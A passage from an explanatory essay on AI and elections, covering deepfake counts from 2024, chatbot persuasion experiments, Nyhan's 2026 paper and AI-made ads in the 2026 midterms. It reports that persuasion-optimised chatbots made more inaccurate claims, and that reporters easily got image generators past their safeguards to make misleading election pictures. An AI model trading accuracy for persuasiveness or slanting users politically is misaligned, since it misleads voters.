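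The weaker result for video fits the theory poorly. The legal scholars who coined the term "liar's dividend" expected deepfakes to make false denials believable, but in these experiments the lie worked best on written reports, which people could dismiss as fake long before AI. Simon and Altay therefore doubt that AI gives a dishonest politician much advantage over plain lying. But the experiments ended in 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI video, and Schiff and colleagues say their most recent study suggests that false claims of deepfakes may work better as awareness grows. Trump's crowd claim was about a photograph, so neither the text nor the video result applies to it directly.

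Farid's broader fear has less evidence behind it. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which seeing a deepfake made people find all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them it was fake. Participants saw one short clip and the researchers did not follow up, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. It might also build up over hundreds of clips, which nobody has tested.

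### How many fakes there were

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world in 2024 and judged whether each involved an intent to deceive. A forged clip of a candidate counted as deceptive, while a parody, an openly translated speech or a chatbot's error did not. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases. Of the other 39, four were financial scams that used politicians' faces and 35 were political deceptions.

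They then estimated that each deceptive item would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. One supposed AI video turned out to feature a hired actor. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which tracked misinformation about the US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-made content.

The finding that half the cases were not deceptive is weak evidence about harm, because 35 successful deceptions would be enough to cause it. The cost estimate is more useful, but it covers only one fake. The magician told reporters that the Biden audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Without AI, a thousand tailored recordings at a few hundred dollars each would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kapoor and Narayanan reply, much as Simon, Altay and Mercier had in 2023, that the hard part is distribution. The robocall supports their point, since Kramer still needed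 a voter list, a calling firm and a telephone carrier, and investigators traced the calls back to him through those companies.

Simon and Altay collected similar counts from several countries. They had co-written the sceptical 2023 paper *Misinformation reloaded?*, so they were in effect checking their own forecast.

| Where | What people counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
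| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organization | Its 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

In Britain, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes during the general election. These counts come from different places and methods, but they are all low, which is hard to reconcile with the flood that people had predicted.

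But these counts cover items, not views, so they fall short of the standard Nyhan and his co-authors set in *Nature*. A clip with 20 million views counts the same as one nobody watched. Fact-checkers also choose what to check, and they can miss a convincing fake. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the *WIRED* database may have many gaps. Another list, from the German Marshall Fund, has 133 entries, though it starts in September 2023.

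A study co-written by Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth, found that AI-generated pictures "generate less virality than traditional memes", though some did go viral. Chang told Tuquero that accounts with large followings on platforms such as Instagram use AI less. The gap may therefore be partly due to the smaller followings of the accounts that posted the images rather than to the images themselves. A picture that Trump reposted did not have that disadvantage.

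Tuquero concluded in December 2024 that the expected avalanche of AI misinformation never came. The viral falsehoods about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines were mostly text posts and real footage taken out of context. Trump did not need AI to spread his repeated claim that immigrants were being brought in to vote illegally, and in an October poll more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. Even a Russian network accusing Harris of a hit-and-run used an actor in a staged video.

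All of this is consistent with Nyhan's position in 2023, and the 2024 US campaign did not produce the convincing case he had said was missing. Simon and Altay go somewhat further and argue that the evidence rules out "strong, measurable effects" but not subtle ones. They reason that if AI had swayed many voters, there would probably have been a gap between the polls and the results.

That works only for a large swing. Several national polling averages missed the margin between Trump and Harris by more than two points, and a small effect could easily hide inside an error of that size. (Polls had also understated Trump's support in 2016 and 2020, so AI is an unlikely explanation for the miss.)

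### Precautions and small races

Concern about AI misinformation may have helped limit it. The FCC confirmed within weeks of the robocall that existing law covers AI voices in such calls, and sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. OpenAI blocked users from making images of real people, and OpenAI and Meta said their tools rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, one of the researchers behind the liar's dividend experiments, told Tuquero that detection, public awareness and outright bans "all mattered". If he is right, the low counts partly reflect these precautions and are a poor guide to what would happen in an election without them.

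The precautions didn't always work, though. PolitiFact easily got Meta's image generator to produce pictures that would have supported the story about Haitians and pets. When NPR tested the generator on X in mid-August, it produced images of people apparently stuffing ballot drop boxes. Anyone determined to make a fake could have made one, so the safeguards probably explain only part of the shortage of fakes. Legal deterrence may explain more of it, but that deterrence looks weaker since Kramer's acquittal and his refusal to pay.

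Schiff also specified which election he meant, saying that misleading claims about where and how to vote were unlikely to have been decisive "in at least the presidential election". A town council race can be decided by a few dozen votes, usually with no polling beforehand and few reporters to look into a strange phone call. The New Hampshire robocall came to light within a day, partly because Kramer had made the caller ID show a well-connected party veteran's number, and confused voters called her back. A similar call to fewer voters, showing a number that nobody answers, might never have been recorded in any database.

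## Persuasive chatbots, AI campaign ads and Nyhan's 2026 paper

In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published experiments in which short conversations with chatbots changed people's political attitudes. These experiments are the strongest new evidence against Nyhan's position. He based his 2023 statement that persuasion is very difficult on studies of door-knocking and advertising, but a chatbot can answer a voter's objections, unlike a leaflet or a TV ad.

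### The chatbot experiments

For the *Nature* paper *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned each participant to chat with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The conversations lasted three to five rounds of messages, and the researchers measured how much participants' support changed. The figures below are from AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

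| Country | Participants | Shift among voters who favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 2,300 | 3.9 points toward Harris, 1.5 points toward Trump (on a 100-point scale) |
| Canada | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | about 10 points |

The shift toward Harris was roughly four times the effect of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on Massachusetts residents' support for a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

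The effects were smallest in the United States, the country Nyhan mostly talks about. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on both papers, notes that the chatbots persuaded only people who initially opposed the candidate, and worked less well when they discussed personality instead of policy. These results fit the older research, which found that campaigns struggle most when voters have a party to guide them and already know the candidates, as most Americans knew Donald Trump by late 2024.

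In the *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than one percentage point. This weakens the case for the fear Sam Altman and Stuart Russell expressed in 2023, which was mainly about personalization. But it is not very reassuring, because the most persuasive model moved people who disagreed with it by about 25 points without much personalization.

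Hackenburg and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims and found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When they told one version of GPT-4o to pack its arguments with facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the *Nature* experiments, most claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones in all three countries. AIhub reports that a model became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts.

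None of this shows that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce 20 facts in a few minutes may run out of good ones and start making them up. Either way, the chatbot that voters find most convincing is likely to be one of the less reliable ones.

The effects faded but didn't disappear. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the original shift remained after more than a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% remained after a month. In June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported a much smaller but still detectable effect after five to ten months. Its finding that AI was more persuasive than expert humans contradicted the *Science* commentary, which about six months earlier had judged AI to be a very good persuader but "likely not superhuman".

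The comparison with ordinary campaigning has also changed. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots did better than standard campaign advertising, though some models were more persuasive than others. In August 2025, the researchers recruited people online and had some of them chat with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. The chatbots argued against a $15 minimum wage or for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. On immigration, another group watched a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. Joshua Kalla's earlier work with David Broockman is among the best evidence that campaigns rarely persuade anyone, so he has no record of overrating persuasion.

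"Very difficult" therefore no longer accurately describes persuading a voter who is already talking to a capable chatbot, except perhaps in an American presidential race. But the researchers recruited people and assigned them a conversation, while a campaign would first have to get voters to start one.

### "Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade"

Nyhan's fullest statement on AI is *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (current version 7 May 2026), which he wrote with the political scientists Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez. In the abstract, they say fears about AI's effects on what people see and believe "are likely to outstrip reality". They expect AI to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour more than it transforms how people relate to politics. They think most people will still see little political news however widely AI spreads, and that it will be hard to "durably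 change public opinion at scale".

This claim is more careful than the one in 2023. It is about lasting change across a whole population, so an experiment in which a chatbot moves someone by ten points wouldn't contradict it. It is also a forecast, and the part about political news is easier to defend. People who never read about politics can now get a free explanation of any bill in Congress, but they already had access to plenty of free explanations and didn't read them.

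The four authors do expect larger effects in two places. AI relaxes "constraints on monitoring and production for lower-capacity actors", meaning groups or governments that lack the staff and money for such work. In 2017, Pan, Gary King and Margaret Roberts estimated that the Chinese government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year, and that government employees write most of them. Few governments could pay for that much labour. With a language model, a much poorer government could produce posts on a similar scale and use software to identify critics from what its citizens write.

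Monitoring may be more worrying than persuasion because it doesn't require changing anyone's mind. A government that can identify 500 likely protest organizers may not care what the other ten million people think of its posts. The usual arguments that few people see such content and that voters are hard to persuade don't make monitoring less worrying.

The other danger is that state control over AI development could embed "regime-preferred narratives into the technology". China, for example, has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023. A state can also influence a model less directly, by controlling much of the text available to train it.

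This warning is in some tension with the rest of the abstract. If people's views are so hard to change, a chatbot that repeats the official line shouldn't change them much either. The most likely explanation is that an election campaign and an authoritarian state are very different settings. Campaign messages compete with the other side's, and voters can ignore both. A state-approved chatbot may have no rival, and people will use it for homework and recipes even if they don't care about politics, so over many years it can shape what they take for granted.

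But that answer creates a problem for the optimistic half of the argument. A popular chatbot in a democracy also has a large audience that came for other reasons, so its owner could give it a political slant without needing to lure voters into a conversation. Competition between companies offers some protection, but only for people who use more than one chatbot or hear about the slant from someone else.

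### How both can be true

The experiments measure the effect of a conversation on people who have one. Nyhan and his co-authors are talking about the whole public. A rough way to get from one to the other is:

average shift = effect per conversation × share of voters who take part × share of the effect that lasts

The effects in the table below come from the *Nature* experiments, in which roughly one third of the effect remained after a month. The situations and the shares of voters taking part are assumptions.

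| Assumed situation | Effect (points) | Take part | Lasts | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One campaign's chatbot in a US presidential race | 3.9 | 2% | one third | 0.03 |
| Wider use, with an effect like Canada's or Poland's | 10 | 8% | one third | 0.27 |
| The same conversations just before the vote | 10 | 8% | all | 0.8 |
| Half of all voters take part | 10 | 50% | one third | 1.7 |

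These figures are probably too high because they are calculated as if every participant starts out opposed to the candidate and all the chatbots argue for the same side. If both campaigns ran equally good chatbots, much of the effect would cancel out. Many people can also feel slightly warmer toward a candidate and still vote for the other one, so a one-point shift on a 100-point attitude scale does not equal a one-percentage-point shift in the vote.

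The first row is close to Nyhan's view, with a real effect on individuals and almost none on the electorate. The third row fits his view less well. The qualifier "durably" matters much more for public opinion than for an election, where an effect has to last only until the person votes. A shift of 0.8 points could decide a close race without showing up in the polls.

The disagreement is mostly about the second number, the share of voters who take part. Both sides can accept a ten-point effect and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the total effect.

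### Cost and delivery

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. Their approach used an old distinction in political science between receiving a message and accepting it, and combined two survey experiments with a simulation of a real campaign.

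That saving is useful but modest, and it may be available only for a small audience. Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional persuasion is currently much easier to scale. A campaign can buy another million views of a TV ad, but it can't buy people's willingness to argue with a chatbot about tariffs. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at MIT who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, has also raised the problem of delivery.

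The estimates may be out of date, because Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as ads, while the later experiments found them more persuasive. If a conversation is now twice as persuasive and finding a willing voter costs the same, the cost per persuaded voter halves, though willing voters are still scarce.

Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, describes campaigns' growing use of chatbots and warns that voters may receive false information or promises the campaign doesn't endorse. American campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI reportedly now replies to voters by text on behalf of some campaigns, and covert influence operations use it similarly. Text messages reach people who would never visit a campaign's website,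 although many of them will delete the messages.

A better reply to the delivery argument is that voters now go to chatbots on their own. Hundreds of millions of people use one every week, and some of them ask about politics. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is a small share, but it is about 21 million people.

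Jonathan Nagler of New York University examined two collections of chatbot conversations and found that between 5% and 18% of queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. The chatbots in the experiments, by contrast, argued for one side because researchers had told them to. So the 8% in the table above is a high estimate of exposure to persuasion.

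Factual answers can still affect who votes. Kevin Greene of Princeton tested chatbots on when, where and how to vote and who is eligible. He found that most answers were accurate, about 92% to 95% of them, with lower accuracy in Spanish. Assuming each of those 21 million people had asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.7 million would have received a wrong answer. Many of the errors would be harmless, and some people would check elsewhere. But a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting even if nobody meant to deceive them, and Nyhan's argument about persuasion does not cover such errors.

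### The Los Angeles mayoral race

Nyhan returned to AI-made campaign material in *AI has invaded the L.A. mayor's race*, a *Los Angeles Times* article of 18 May 2026. Spencer Pratt, a Republican and former reality TV star, was running for mayor against the incumbent, Karen Bass. His supporters were making AI videos of him as Batman or Luke Skywalker rescuing the city from villainous Democrats. Pratt's campaign did not make the videos, but he shared them with his followers.

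Nyhan told the newspaper that there is "a lot more fear about the effects of AI in politics than evidence." He said people had often used AI in 2024 to make "obviously false" images that were funny, enraging or attention-grabbing. He described it as "more of a mechanism for reaching your base" than a way to persuade voters who are undecided or might stay home. He told NPR much the same in 2024, adding that memes might mobilize people with the most extreme views. Meghan Daum, a columnist who endorsed Pratt, thought the videos would repel undecided voters, but told the newspaper that others saw them as a way to excite people who had not voted before.

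The audience figures in the article support Nyhan's view. An ordinary ad in which Pratt stood outside his opponents' homes, and then in front of the trailer on his burnt-out lot, had more views on his X account than any of the AI videos he had shared. The ad had more than 14 million views. Los Angeles has 3.8 million people, so at least ten million of those views were repeats or came from people outside the city, most of whom could not vote there.

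Pratt had seemed likely to reach the November runoff, but Washington Monthly (2026) reported on 9 June that Bass and Nithya Raman, a Democratic city councilmember, had advanced instead. The result is little evidence of the videos' effect, because nobody knows how Pratt would have done without them. A Republican consultant told the *Los Angeles Times* that Pratt had been "kind of a laughingstock" at first and had greatly exceeded expectations, but he credited a televised debate rather than the Batman video.

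### Deepfake ads and the 2026 midterms

The AI ads about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, are harder to dismiss than Batman cartoons because they looked real. In one from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, an AI-made Talarico recited social media posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, and added comments such as "So true." The Express Tribune (2026) noted that the words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in the lower right-hand corner. A group called Citizens for Sanity posted six more AI ads mocking him. In one, according to PolitiFact, he appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist".

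His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released another in September. Walker reports that it used remarks Talarico had really made, but changed some of the wording and sometimes removed the context. It is a deepfake by any normal definition, though much of what the fake Talarico says is close to the truth. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought Paxton would have done better to use the quotations alone, because voters in both parties distrust AI. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, warned that a video of a politician doing something bad can leave viewers with negative feelings even when they know it is fake.

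Nyhan's research on exposure is of limited use for ads like these, because a campaign pays to show them to voters who never looked for them. His argument about persuasion is more relevant. If the 2020 experiment with a fake Elizabeth Warren scandal is still a good guide, the Talarico ads probably worked about as well as other negative advertising, which is not very well. But that experiment used older technology, so it needs repeating.

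Spending on AI-made campaign ads grew quickly in 2026. By 4 September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, up from 33 in May, and just under $80 million spent on them. The project called this an undercount. In late October, Rogelberg (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* and found that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the final total was over 3,000 times the 2024 amount and that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

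The increase of "over 3,000 times" is so large mostly because the starting point was tiny, about $62,000 for the whole 2024 cycle. The $187 million is under 2% of the $10.8 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact projected in 2025 for political advertising in the midterms. That figure is what campaigns paid to show the ads. If the final count used a definition like Wesleyan's, it includes ads with nothing more deceptive than an AI-made background. Still, 2024 is now a poor guide to how often campaigns use AI, and the low counts from that year can't be used to make the same argument about 2026.

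Spending figures don't show whether the ads changed any votes, and the early assessments are more informative about other problems. In their review of 19 November, Bode and Groome report that election officials worry mainly about whether AI gives accurate information about elections and whether AI-made content will weaken trust in them. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, cite one such case, reported by the Los Angeles County registrar, in which people used AI during California's June primary to alter public footage of ballot counting and support claims of fraud. They also write that officials now worry less about a fake candidate ad than about fake evidence for whatever conspiracy theory is popular on election night.

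Altered footage of this kind fits Nyhan's view that AI mostly reinforces what people already believe, since it appeals mainly to people who already suspect fraud. It can still do harm. Claims of fraud in the 2020 election spread without any AI, and a convincing video of ballots going missing would make the next such claims seem better supported.
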